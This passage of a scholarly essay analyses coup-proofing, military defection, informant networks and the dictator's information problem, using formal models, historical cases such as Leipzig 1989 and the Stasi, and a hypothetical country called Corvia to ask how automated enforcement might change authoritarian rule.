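In their model, M is the army's fighting strength, which combines its resources with its general's competence. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and the enemy has a strength of T. The enemy can be foreign or domestic. The army defeats the enemy with probability M/(M + T), and a coup succeeds with probability M/(M + 1). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. If he stays loyal, he can expect

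b × M/(M + T).

If he attempts a coup, he has to win twice, and can expect

M/(M + 1) × M/(M + T) − c.

He therefore stays loyal if

T ≥ (M/c) × (M/(M + 1) − b − c).

Suppose Corvia's army is four times as strong as the president's defences, the general's position is worth 0.4, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.2. He then prefers a coup when the enemy's strength, T, is below 4. Against an enemy with a strength of 1, he can expect 0.44 from a coup and 0.32 from loyalty, so he stages a coup. Against an enemy with a strength of 12, he can expect nothing from a coup and 0.1 from loyalty. He stays loyal because the enemy would probably defeat him even if he took power.

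In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always avoid a coup by choosing a general from a privileged group and, if necessary, giving him a smaller army. A coup becomes possible when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a large threat may provide a large army, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general can use that army in a coup. A ruler who expects a small threat and provides a small army is safe from the general, but may lose to the enemy.

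McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups are less likely during wars and international crises. This fits their model, since rulers and generals can both see the danger in wartime, but it also fits simpler explanations, such as that an army at the front has fewer opportunities to seize the capital. The model depends on how far rulers and generals disagree about threats, which nobody has measured directly.

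The argument implies that a ruler who automates the police but keeps a human army could give generals more reason to seize power. If machines made uprisings easy to suppress, a general who took over would control those machines and face little threat of revolt. The president of Corvia would then have to weaken the army or pay its commanders more.

### Loyal subordinates and competent ones

Rulers are often said to prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates to talented ones who might replace them. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain this preference with a formal model. A competent adviser is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, and so knows when betrayal is worthwhile. A less perceptive adviser is safer and cheaper to keep, but wastes resources on threats that are not serious. In a later survey, *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024),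 they observe that dictators almost always end up poorly informed and surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates.

McMahon and Slantchev think a ruler doesn't have to choose between loyal and competent commanders. In their model, a competent general costs no more than an incompetent one, but weapons are expensive, so it is better to hire the best general available and give him fewer tanks. They tested the idea on Saddam, who is often cited for promoting cronies. If he had tolerated able commanders only because of the war with Iran, he should have removed them when it ended in 1988. Of the 27 members of the high command in the last two years of the war, 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two died, two retired, and the fate of four is unknown.

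That evidence covers one ruler and 27 men, all of whom had already survived years of Saddam's scrutiny. The two models also define competence differently. For McMahon and Slantchev it is the ability to win battles, and for Egorov and Sonin it is the ability to judge who will win. It is much easier for a ruler to limit a general's supply of tanks than to limit what a clever head of the secret police notices.

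Gunitsky argues that capable machines with no ambitions of their own would free dictators from this trade-off, though the engineers who maintained them could become a new Praetorian Guard.

### Joining the side that will win

Even a general with a strong army cannot be sure it will follow him. In *Seizing Power*, Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is more like a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, than a battle or an election.

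Suppose a colonel in Corvia hears that somebody has attacked the palace. He may like the president, but his one regiment probably won't decide the outcome. His choice does affect whether he ends the day on the winning side or in front of a firing squad. If he thinks most other officers will back the coup, he should back it too. If they all reason this way, the coup succeeds even if every one of them wanted it to fail. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said they considered their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

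This explains why plotters hurry to the radio station. Singh in effect advises them to announce that the army has already joined them, rather than talk about the government's crimes. If the other officers believe the announcement, they soon do join. It also explains why a few units can take a country while most of the army stays in barracks, as the two brigades nearest the capital might in Corvia. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, models coups similarly and derives each participant's weight from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, so additional people with none of these add nothing.

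The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that superior force is not enough. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. But Yeltsin's side spread the word that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became so unsure of their own soldiers that they called off the attack on the parliament building.

Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers were gaining support until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress them, and officers who believed the emperor was divine could not refuse. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz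 adds a case from Singh's own research, a 1967 coup in Ghana that collapsed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

The theory can mostly accommodate the Japanese and Turkish cases, since an emperor's order or a crowd around a tank also changes what officers expect other officers to do. The Ghanaian case is harder to fit. Some soldiers do act on conviction, and a few of them in the right place can change everyone else's expectations.

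### When soldiers refuse to fire

An army can bring down a ruler without attempting a coup by letting a popular uprising succeed. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so its officers have little reason to kill for the old ruler. They will fight hard only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite. In 2011, for example, Egypt's generals declined to fire on the crowds in Cairo and took over the government when President Mubarak fell.

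Refusing to carry out orders and changing sides both count as defection. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied its effects on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. The study counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. It counted security forces as defecting if they stopped carrying out the regime's orders on a large scale, which excluded ordinary desertions.

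By these definitions, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Security forces defected in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones. In an earlier article with the same title (2008), Chenoweth and Stephan reported that defection made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed.

The last figure makes sense as a ratio of odds. If a campaign's odds of success were one to two without large-scale defection, they would be 23 to one with it. The figure can't be a ratio of probabilities, because about a quarter of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded without large-scale defection. The success rate without defection was therefore at least a third, and no probability can be 46 times as high as that. Defection nearly guaranteed success in these data, but many campaigns won without it.

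The main criticism of the dataset is that it probably omits many failures. If police arrest the organisers before 1,000 people have gathered, the dataset records no campaign. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), also argued that the dataset left out eligible campaigns and classed some campaigns that involved rioting as nonviolent. For a ruler with good surveillance, the missing failures matter most, because in those cases the police never had to face a crowd.

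Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If soldiers join the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, some defect because a campaign is already succeeding.

### Leipzig and Beijing

By the autumn of 1989, people in Leipzig, East Germany, were gathering every Monday after prayers at the Nikolaikirche, a city-centre church, to demand political reform. On 8 October, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, told regional officials to prevent further disturbances. The next day, about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi officers and factory militiamen were ready in and around the city. A militia commander had written in the local newspaper that his men would stop the counter-revolution with weapons in hand if necessary, and hospitals had prepared for casualties.

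About 70,000 people came, several times as many as the week before. Around six in the evening, loudspeakers across the city broadcast an appeal for calm. The conductor Kurt Masur had written it with a theologian, a cabaret performer and three local Communist Party secretaries, who had no permission from Berlin.

Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, had to decide what to do. He telephoned Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the national leadership, and Krenz promised to call back. As the crowd approached the main railway station, Hackenberg could wait no longer, and the police received orders to pull back and act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz called to approve the decision, the march had passed. Honecker resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

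Four months before the Leipzig march, China's leaders had faced a similar decision in Beijing. Their first attempt to bring troops into the city, in May, failed when residents blocked the roads and argued with the soldiers. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. His superiors replaced him and later sent him to prison. On the night of 3 June the 38th Army went in under another commander and fired on the crowds. Estimates of how many people the army killed that night range from several hundred to a few thousand.

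The two armies were made up of similar kinds of people. Many of the militiamen in Leipzig lived in the city and might have had to attack colleagues or relatives, and some had failed to report for duty. The Chinese government brought in troops from distant provinces, who had fewer ties to the crowd. Those troops also had little reason to doubt who would win, because Deng Xiaoping had made his decision and removed the officials who opposed it. In Leipzig, Hackenberg could not even get an answer from Berlin. An official who ordered a massacre for a leadership that might not last had to consider what the next government would do to him. This fear was reasonable, since in 1997 a German court sentenced Krenz to six and a half years in prison over killings at the Wall. None of these restraints is reliable, and Iran's security forces fired on protesters as recently as January 2026.

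Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they have relatives in it, expect the government to change soon or fear prison. None of these motives applies to a machine. Its designers could program it not to fire on unarmed people, but a ruler who bought it to replace unreliable soldiers would have little reason to want that. A human commander could still hold the machines back, however. Hackenberg held back the forces in Leipzig, and he could have made the same decision if the 8,000 men under him had been machines that took his orders.

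## How many enforcers and informants have past regimes used?

East Germany, which failed to stop the Leipzig march, probably had the largest secret police in history relative to its population. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about one employee for every 180 people. Poland's communist secret police had about one officer for every 1,600 people in 1989, and the Gestapo, the secret police of Nazi Germany, had about one for every 10,000 before the Second World War. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much human labour coercion has needed, because the agencies did different jobs and writers often copy the figures from one another without checking them.

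### The Stasi's staff and informants

At the end of October 1989, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees. Its last full statistics on informants, from December 1988, listed 173,081 for its domestic departments. East Germany had about 16.6 million people, so it had one Stasi employee for every 182 people, and one employee or informant for every 63.

Thomson compares the secret police of six communist states in Central and Eastern Europe in *Watching the Watchers*. In the early 1950s, East Germany's Stasi was the smallest relative to population, with 0.6 officers per 1,000 citizens, and Poland's secret police was the largest, with 1.4. By 1989, East Germany's figure had risen to about 5.5, while Poland's had fallen to about 0.6.

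According to *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015), a collection of essays from the Stasi archive, the Stasi grew fastest between 1968 and 1982. Relations with the West improved in those years. West German relatives could visit again, Western correspondents reported from East Berlin, and teenagers on the two sides wrote to one another. Party leaders thought these contacts would bring in hostile ideas, and the Stasi proposed more surveillance to keep them out. Hiring slowed from 1983 because the state was running out of money.

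The number of informants is less certain than the number of staff. The archive usually gives a total of 189,000. Its online collection, the Stasi-Mediathek, attributes 173,000 of them to the domestic departments and most of the rest to the foreign intelligence branch. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian who worked at the archive, argued in *Stasi konkret* (2013) that there were only 109,000.

The Bundestag's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (2013), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question about the dispute, explains the gap. The Stasi had 109,281 informants in its main categories. It also had about 30,000 files on people who provided flats, telephones or postal addresses for secret contacts, and 33,000 on "social collaborators", who supported the state openly and also helped the Stasi. Kowalczuk left out both groups, as well as about 15,000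 foreign intelligence agents, some of whom the Stasi may already have included in its other totals.

The archive then checked samples of the disputed files and published the results in BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Of 502 usable files on secret meeting places, 245 involved no recruited civilian, often because Stasi officers had rented the flat themselves under a cover story. The Stasi had moved most such files into a separate category by the end of 1984, so the sample does not show that half of the 30,000 were fictitious. Of 144 social collaborators in the district of Nordhausen, 51 reported only on matters at work, 43 also passed on information from their private lives, and 13 had no reports in their files.

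The archive kept both groups in its total but warned that the Stasi's statistics count files rather than activity, and that many informants' files had sat untouched in officers' cabinets for long periods. Counting staff and informants together, the Stasi had one person for every 59 East Germans by the archive's count and one for every 83 by Kowalczuk's. The number of people actually supplying information must have been lower, but nobody knows by how much.

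Few of the Stasi's informants spied on the organised opposition. Münkel puts the number assigned to infiltrate circles that the Stasi considered hostile at just under 4,000. More than 90,000 kept watch over a particular area, usually their own workplace. According to Zwie-Gespräch (1994), a periodical about the Stasi's legacy, only about 12,000 officers, or 15 per cent of the staff, ran the 109,281 informants in the main categories, an average of about nine each.

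### Checking the popular figures

Several widely repeated numbers come from *Stasi* (1999), a popular history by the American journalist John Koehler. Koehler wrote that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had 480,000 full-time agents for 280 million people, or one for every 5,830. The last figure is ten times too high, because 280 million divided by 480,000 is about 583. Kirkus Reviews repeated all three numbers in its review of the book without correcting the error. Tom Hitchcock, writing in a history magazine at the University of Sheffield, repeated only the 5,830, so readers can't spot the mistake from his article alone.

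Jens Gieseke, a contributor to Münkel's collection, gives almost 600 Soviet citizens for each KGB employee, which confirms the correction. Relative to population, the Stasi was about three times as large as the KGB, not 32 times as large, as Koehler's figure implies.

Koehler took his comparison with the Gestapo from the Nazi hunter Simon Wiesenthal, as Publishers Weekly's *Stasi* notes. Wiesenthal compared 40,000 Gestapo officials for 80 million Germans (one per 2,000) with 102,000 Stasi officials for 17 million East Germans (one per 167). Both staff figures are too high, but the Gestapo ratio is roughly right for the last year of the war, and the Stasi ratio is roughly right for 1989. The Gestapo ratio is badly wrong for the 1930s, when the Gestapo was much smaller.

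The claim that the Stasi had one informant for every 6.5 people also comes from Koehler, who reached it by adding an estimate of part-time informants. That ratio implies about 2.6 million informants, and no Stasi record supports a number that large. The closest support in his book is a former Stasi colonel's guess that there might have been two million if occasional helpers were included. Even two million would be only one for every 8.5 people. Counting occasional helpers also puts someone who once answered an officer's question about a neighbour in the same category as someone who met a handler every fortnight for ten years.

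Koehler also repeated an early estimate of 500,000 informants. Later writers may have arrived at similar numbers by confusing everyone who ever informed with those who were informing at one time. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who found that about 620,000 people had informed for the Stasi at some point, compared with 189,000 in 1989. DW's *Stasi past* (2011) gives 500,000 informants and a staff of 274,000 "at its peak", and says this made one agent for every 166 citizens, but a staff of 274,000 would have made one for every 61. The staff figure looks like a total for everyone the Stasi employed over four decades, which other estimates put at about 250,000.

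Historians who have worked with the Stasi's own statistics disagree about whether it had 109,000 or 189,000 informants at the end, but neither side supports a figure of half a million.

### Why the Gestapo could be small

The Gestapo had about 7,000 employees in 1937 and about 32,000 in late 1944, when many worked in occupied countries. In *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), the historian Robert Gellately described how few officials its local offices had. The office in Essen had 43 officials in 1937 for a city of about 650,000. The office in Würzburg had 28 for all of Lower Franconia, a region of about 840,000 people.

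The Würzburg Gestapo had too few officials, 28 for 840,000 people, to watch everyone, so it relied heavily on denunciations from the public. Gellately examined 175 of its files on people suspected of sexual relations or friendship with Jews. Denunciations from the public started 57 per cent of the cases, and the Gestapo's own observations started only one case. Some informers believed in the regime's racial laws, while others wanted to get rid of a husband, a business rival or a noisy neighbour.

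That share is unusually high because the offence involved love affairs and friendships, which the police rarely see but a landlady might. Reinhard Mann had earlier studied 825 Gestapo files from Düsseldorf covering many kinds of offence, and found that reports from the public started 26 per cent of the cases. The Gestapo's own observations and paid informants started another 15 per cent. Most of the rest came from interrogations, other police forces, public offices and Nazi organisations.

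Eric Johnson, in *Nazi Terror* (1999), warned against concluding from such files that Germans simply policed themselves. In Krefeld, Cologne and the surrounding area, he found, the Gestapo actively hunted Communists, Jews and other groups the regime had singled out, using raids, informants and torture. It often let other Germans off with a warning for joking about Hitler or listening to the BBC. There were many more officials per target than per inhabitant, so the national ratio understates how heavily a Communist or a Jew in Krefeld was policed.

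Other organisations also did work that the Gestapo would otherwise have needed staff for. Storm troopers and police had destroyed the opposition parties by 1934, before the Gestapo reached its pre-war size. The criminal police and the uniformed police made arrests, the SS ran the concentration camps, and the Nazi Party had hundreds of thousands of block wardens who watched the households in their street.

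The Stasi was much more suspicious of volunteers than the Gestapo. Bernd Florath, another contributor to Münkel's collection, explains that it relied less and less on spontaneous denunciations because it could not be sure of the motives behind them. It preferred informants whom it had investigated, recruited and instructed. The Stasi therefore kept files on the people who supplied the kind of information that the Gestapo often got from strangers. East Germans still denounced one another, but they might go to a manager, a trade union official or a party secretary instead of the Stasi.

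This makes a low ratio hard to interpret. A regime with few secret police may police its population lightly, or it may have many people who are willing to help the police without pay.

### Other communist states and British India

The figures for Poland and Romania below come from *A Handbook of the Communist Security Apparatus in East Central Europe* (edited by Krzysztof Persak and Łukasz Kamiński, 2005). In British India, a colonial case, roughly 200,000 police officers served in the provinces under direct British rule, where the 1931 census counted about 271 million people. These were ordinary police, and the colonial government's political intelligence staff was tiny by comparison, so the British India row is not directly comparable with the others. Most of the figures are rounded.

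| Regime and year | Population | Full-time staff | Informants | People per employee | People per employee or informant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1988–89 | 16.6 million | 91,015 | 173,081 | 182 | 63 | Münkel; Bundestag |
| Soviet Union, about 1990 | 280 million | 480,000 | No reliable count | 583 | Unknown | Koehler, corrected |
| Romania, 1989 | 23 million | 39,000, including 23,000 security troops | Disputed | 590 | Unknown | Persak and Kamiński |
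| Poland, 1989 | 38 million | 24,000 | 90,000 | 1,600 | 330 | Persak and Kamiński |
| Nazi Germany, 1937 | 68 million | 7,000 | No national count | 9,700 | Unknown | Gellately and other historians |
| Nazi Germany, 1944 | 80 million | 32,000, including staff abroad | No national count | 2,500 | Unknown | Gellately and other historians |
| British India, 1931 | 271 million | 200,000 ordinary police | No national count | 1,400 | Unknown | Census and police estimate |

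Estimates of the number of informants in Romania range from just over 100,000 to over 400,000, depending on whether they count only active informants or everyone on the register. The East German figures also depend on who is counted, but researchers have examined the Stasi's files far more thoroughly.

Corvia has 10,000 secret police, or one for every 2,000 inhabitants, a slightly lower ratio than Poland had in 1989. To match the Stasi's ratio, the president would need about 110,000, more people than his entire security apparatus now employs.

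The British could govern India with so few police because other people kept order in the villages. Headmen and watchmen had to report crimes, and landlords settled many disputes without involving the state. Almost all the police were Indian. An army of around 200,000, of whom about 60,000 were British, backed them up. When crowds attacked railways and police stations during the Quit India movement in August 1942, the police could not cope, and the government brought in more than 50 battalions. The low peacetime ratio depended on most Indians not resisting at the same time.

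### Twenty per thousand

Military planners have tried to estimate how many people it takes to hold down a population that resists. Quinlivan proposed the best-known answer in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). He argued that planners should base the size of a force on the number of inhabitants as well as the number of enemy fighters, because the force has to protect and control everyone. Peaceful countries have one to four police officers per 1,000 people. Security forces reached about 20 per 1,000 in Northern Ireland and in Malaya, where Britain fought a communist insurgency after 1948.

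The American army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 troops per 1,000 residents as a common minimum, but warned that the right number depends on the situation. At this ratio, Iraq's 25 million people would have required 500,000 troops in 2003. The American-led coalition had roughly 150,000 troops there after the invasion, and an insurgency soon developed.

The guideline rests on a few cases, most of them British. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) tested it on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Larger forces did somewhat better on average, but the relationship was weak, and Friedman found no threshold at 20 per 1,000 or anywhere else. One reason may be that governments send more troops to wars they are losing, which makes large forces look less effective than they are. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece et al., 2010) found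 a clearer link when it compared troop numbers with the population of the area where the fighting took place rather than the whole country.

The guideline is therefore useful mainly for its order of magnitude. Corvia has five security employees per 1,000 inhabitants. If most of the population stopped complying, the president might need several times as many, and 20 per 1,000 would mean 400,000 employees. If machines could do the work, a regime that could quickly multiply its forces with them would have less need to keep people compliant.

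### Who is missing from the count, and who should not be in it

Headcounts of secret police include many people who never followed or questioned anybody. The Stasi's 91,015 employees included passport controllers and the shop assistants in the housing estate where the party's leaders lived. According to Gieseke, from the 1960s onwards only a relatively small part of the staff worked on opposition groups, critical writers and the churches. Far more worked on mass surveillance and its bureaucracy.

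The KGB's total included about 220,000 border troops. Excluding them, the KGB had one employee for roughly every 1,100 Soviet citizens. The Stasi's total does not include border troops, because East Germany's belonged to the army. On this basis, the Stasi had about six times as many employees per capita as the KGB. Excluding security troops changes Romania's ratio even more, to one secret police employee for about every 1,500 people, much the same as Poland's.

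Secret police figures leave out other forces. In the late 1980s, East Germany had about 80,000 police, 170,000 soldiers and nearly 50,000 border troops. Together with the Stasi, they numbered about 23 per 1,000 inhabitants, slightly above the guideline for an occupation. The ruling party also had officials in every large workplace, who could block a promotion or a university place without involving the police.

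The Soviet Union had about another 340,000 soldiers stationed in East Germany, and East German leaders could call on them if their own forces proved unreliable. Soviet tanks put down an uprising across East Germany in 1953, and the Soviet army put down another in Hungary in 1956. Thomson notes that the communist leaders in both countries turned to Soviet units because they feared that their own men would refuse orders. If a ruler can borrow an army from a neighbour, the number of loyal people at home is a poor measure of the force available.

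The informant network was also less stable than it looks, because people kept leaving it. If 620,000 people informed at some time and 189,000 were doing so at the end, more than two-thirds had died, stopped or dropped out of contact. Münkel's collection describes people who ended the relationship by telling a friend or a pastor about it, which made them useless to the Stasi. Officers had to keep recruiting to maintain the network, and they investigated each candidate first. A registered informant might report little of value, so the size of the network doesn't show how much the information helped the country's leaders.

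### Did denser policing buy more security?

In East Germany, Poland and Romania, denser policing did not mean that a regime survived longer. East Germany's regime fell almost exactly when its secret police was largest. Poland's communists, with about one-ninth as many secret police per inhabitant, agreed to partly free elections and lost power a few months earlier. Romania's regime collapsed in December 1989, after East Germany's.

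However, the question can't be settled by comparing three regimes that fell in the same year, because they were all reacting to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to keep sending troops to save them. East Germany may also have needed more police than the others to achieve the same result, because its people could watch West German television and West Germany would accept them as citizens if they managed to leave. The Stasi grew because party leaders thought the danger was growing, so a simple comparison makes heavy policing look less effective than it was.

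The years before 1989 better show what the Stasi achieved. In Poland, the independent trade union Solidarity had nearly ten million members by 1981, and the government had to impose martial law to stop it. East Germany had no mass uprising between 1953 and 1989. As late as June 1989, the Stasi (1989) counted about 160 opposition groups, most of them small. Part of the difference had other causes, since Poland had a powerful Catholic Church and East Germany got rid of many critics by letting them go west, sometimes in return for payment. But the Stasi also infiltrated opposition groups and set their members against one another, which probably helped to keep the groups small.

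That kind of policing was much less useful against the 70,000 people who marched in Leipzig. They had no membership list to steal or central committee to infiltrate, and there were too many of them to arrest.

A bigger secret police can also worsen the guardianship dilemma. The KGB was the largest secret police in the world when its chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped organise the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi for 32 years, voted with the rest of the party's leadership to remove Honecker from office in October 1989.

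The Stasi's employees were heavily armed, and the party had selected them for loyalty and paid them well. But as Gieseke points out, they did not resist when the Wall opened, when demonstrators occupied their offices, or when the new government abolished their ministry.

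## Why do feared rulers know so little about discontent?

In June 1989 the Stasi could tell East Germany's leaders roughly how many opposition groups there were. It could not warn them that 70,000 people would march through Leipzig in October, because few of the marchers belonged to a group and many had kept their opinions to themselves.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this general problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. A ruler can also buy loyalty with money and privileges, but people who accept them have good reason to exaggerate their devotion.

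*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader. In December 1989 he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and tens of thousands of people had cheered him in the same square in 1968. This time the crowd jeered, and a video of the speech shows his surprise. He and his wife were dead within four days.

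### How private discontent becomes a revolt

A ruler's opponents can be just as badly informed. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) collects predictions made shortly before major revolutions. Early in 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people of his age would die before revolution came to Russia. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah of Iran would survive the protests. In December, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out.

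Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means saying in public something other than what one privately wants, because of pressure. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying. Let x be a person's private view, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition, and let S be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. Siding with the opposition is worth

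F(S) + N(x),

and siding with the government is worth

f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are the benefits of being known to support each side, and each grows with that side's support. N is the value of honesty, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. As S rises, the opposition becomes more attractive and the government less so. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of S at which they change sides, and the people who hate the government most have the lowest thresholds. The decision doesn't depend on any hope of changing the country, because one person's declaration hardly affects the outcome.

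Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*. For a simple example, suppose two tax offices in Corvia have ten clerks each. The table shows how many other clerks must already be protesting before each clerk will join.

| Office | Thresholds of clerks 1 to 10 | Clerks who protest |
|---|---|---|
| First office, before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| First office, after | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
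| Second office, before | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| Second office, after | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

At first, only clerk 1 protests in each office. Clerk 2 has a threshold of 2, meaning they would join if they saw two others protesting. Then a policeman humiliates clerk 2 in each office, and their thresholds fall to 1. In the first office, clerk 2 joins clerk 1, clerk 3 joins after seeing two protesters, clerk 4 joins after seeing three, and so on until nine are protesting. Clerk 10 never joins because they would need to see more than nine protesters, and there are only nine other clerks. In the second office, the protest stops at two because clerk 3 needs to see three protesters.

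Before the change, nobody could have told the two offices apart by watching them. A survey of private opinion might not have helped either, since the average threshold was 4.7 in one and 4.8 in the other. To predict the revolt, the president would have had to know the thresholds of particular clerks, and the clerks might not have known their own. Singh found similar reasoning among army officers during coups, but the officers had to guess what a few hundred colleagues would do, while citizens have to guess about millions of people.

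Kuran also gives people different weights, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A ruler trying to prevent a cascade would therefore care most about the thresholds of people like the lieutenant.

The theory is hard to test because thresholds become visible only when people act on them. A researcher can always explain a revolution afterwards by saying that the thresholds must have been close together, or a failed protest by saying that there must have been a gap between them. Kuran accepts that his theory is better at explaining why revolutions surprise people than at predicting when they will happen.

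### When the dilemma disappears

Gehlbach and colleagues (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2025) asked whether Wintrobe's conclusion follows from his argument. Repression hides discontent, which makes the ruler less secure. But it also makes him more secure, because mobilising against a revolt is cheaper when the security forces are already on the payroll.

In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both start with the same estimate, p, of the probability that he is, and then see the same public signal, such as the behaviour of a crowd. The crowd always cheers a popular ruler and cheers an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression because more people are afraid to jeer. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his forces, and the opposition sees his decision before choosing whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds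 only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

If the crowd jeers, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular. He mobilises and the opposition stays at home. If the crowd cheers, the probability that he really is popular is

P = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Holding power is worth 1 to either side. Mobilising reduces the ruler's payoff by m, and a challenge reduces the opposition's by k. The opposition stays at home if the probability that the ruler is unpopular, 1 − P, is no higher than k, so the ruler is safe without mobilising. Otherwise he can mobilise and keep power, for a payoff of 1 − m, although there may be no real threat, or he can do nothing and survive with probability P. He does nothing if P is at least 1 − m.

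Suppose that the president of Corvia has a 40 per cent chance of being popular and that a challenge costs the opposition 0.3. The outcome after a cheering crowd then depends on how repressive his regime is:

| Repression | Chance of cheers if he is unpopular | Cost of mobilising | Chance he is popular, given cheers | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 0.8 | 77% | He does not mobilise, and nobody challenges him |
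| Moderate | 50% | 0.5 | 57% | He does not mobilise, and the opposition challenges him |
| Severe | 90% | 0.2 | 43% | He mobilises, and nobody challenges him |

On these numbers, the dilemma begins when an unpopular president has more than about a 29 per cent chance of being cheered. The moderately repressive president is in Ceaușescu's position. He takes the cheers as a good enough sign of his popularity, but the opposition does not, and he loses power 43 per cent of the time. The severely repressive president learns almost nothing from the crowd, but he has so little to lose by mobilising that he does it anyway. The middle outcome occurs only if the ruler is fairly unlikely to be popular from the start. Otherwise, as repression increases, the ruler goes straight from having no dilemma to mobilising every time.

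Wintrobe was right that repression deprives rulers of information about discontent, but a ruler can manage without much of that information if force is cheap enough. Part of the cost of force is paying soldiers and police. If machines made force cheaper to mobilise, more rulers could afford to act against threats that might not exist.

The ruler can also design a controlled election that he always wins if he is popular and sometimes wins through fraud if he is not. Fraud must be just rare enough that a victory persuades the opposition to stay at home. In the moderate case in the table, the best such election raises the president's chance of survival from 57 to 82 per cent. Under severe repression, the election must involve less fraud for people to believe the result, so mobilising remains the better choice.

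A ruler can lose an election that he has rigged. Gehlbach and colleagues mention Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland, who had to step down after losing votes they had allowed. Ceaușescu's elections offered only officially approved candidates, so they could not show how popular he was. When a police state is neither very easy nor very hard to build, a ruler who can hold controlled elections may choose more repression than one who can't, because winning restores some of the credibility that repression destroys.

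In the model, the president and the opposition have the same information. In the moderate case, if reliable secret reports told the president whether he was popular, he could do nothing when he was and mobilise when he was not. This would be worth at least 0.79 to him, compared with 0.57 without the reports. Secret information is therefore valuable to a ruler even if it convinces nobody else.

### Secret channels to the ruler

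In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues that communist regimes lasted longer than most dictatorships partly because they built confidential channels for learning about discontent. He distinguishes information that people volunteer, mainly through complaints and petitions, from information that the state collects without their consent, for example through informants.

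East Germans sent hundreds of thousands of petitions a year, many of them about housing. Somebody with a leaking roof has a good reason to describe it accurately and sign the letter, so officials could learn from petitions where people were unhappy and why. They learned much less about who wanted to get rid of the government. Dimitrov treats a fall in complaints as a bad sign for a regime, because people stop writing when they no longer expect help. An official who saw only the fall might have thought people were more content.

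Many officials handle internal reports before they reach the ruler. A district party secretary whose factories are close to a strike may look incompetent if he says so, and his superior has the same reason to soften the report before passing it on. Communist parties tried to avoid this by having the secret police report separately from the party. Separate reports help if the two organisations have different reasons to lie, but both may want to tell the leader that everything is under control.

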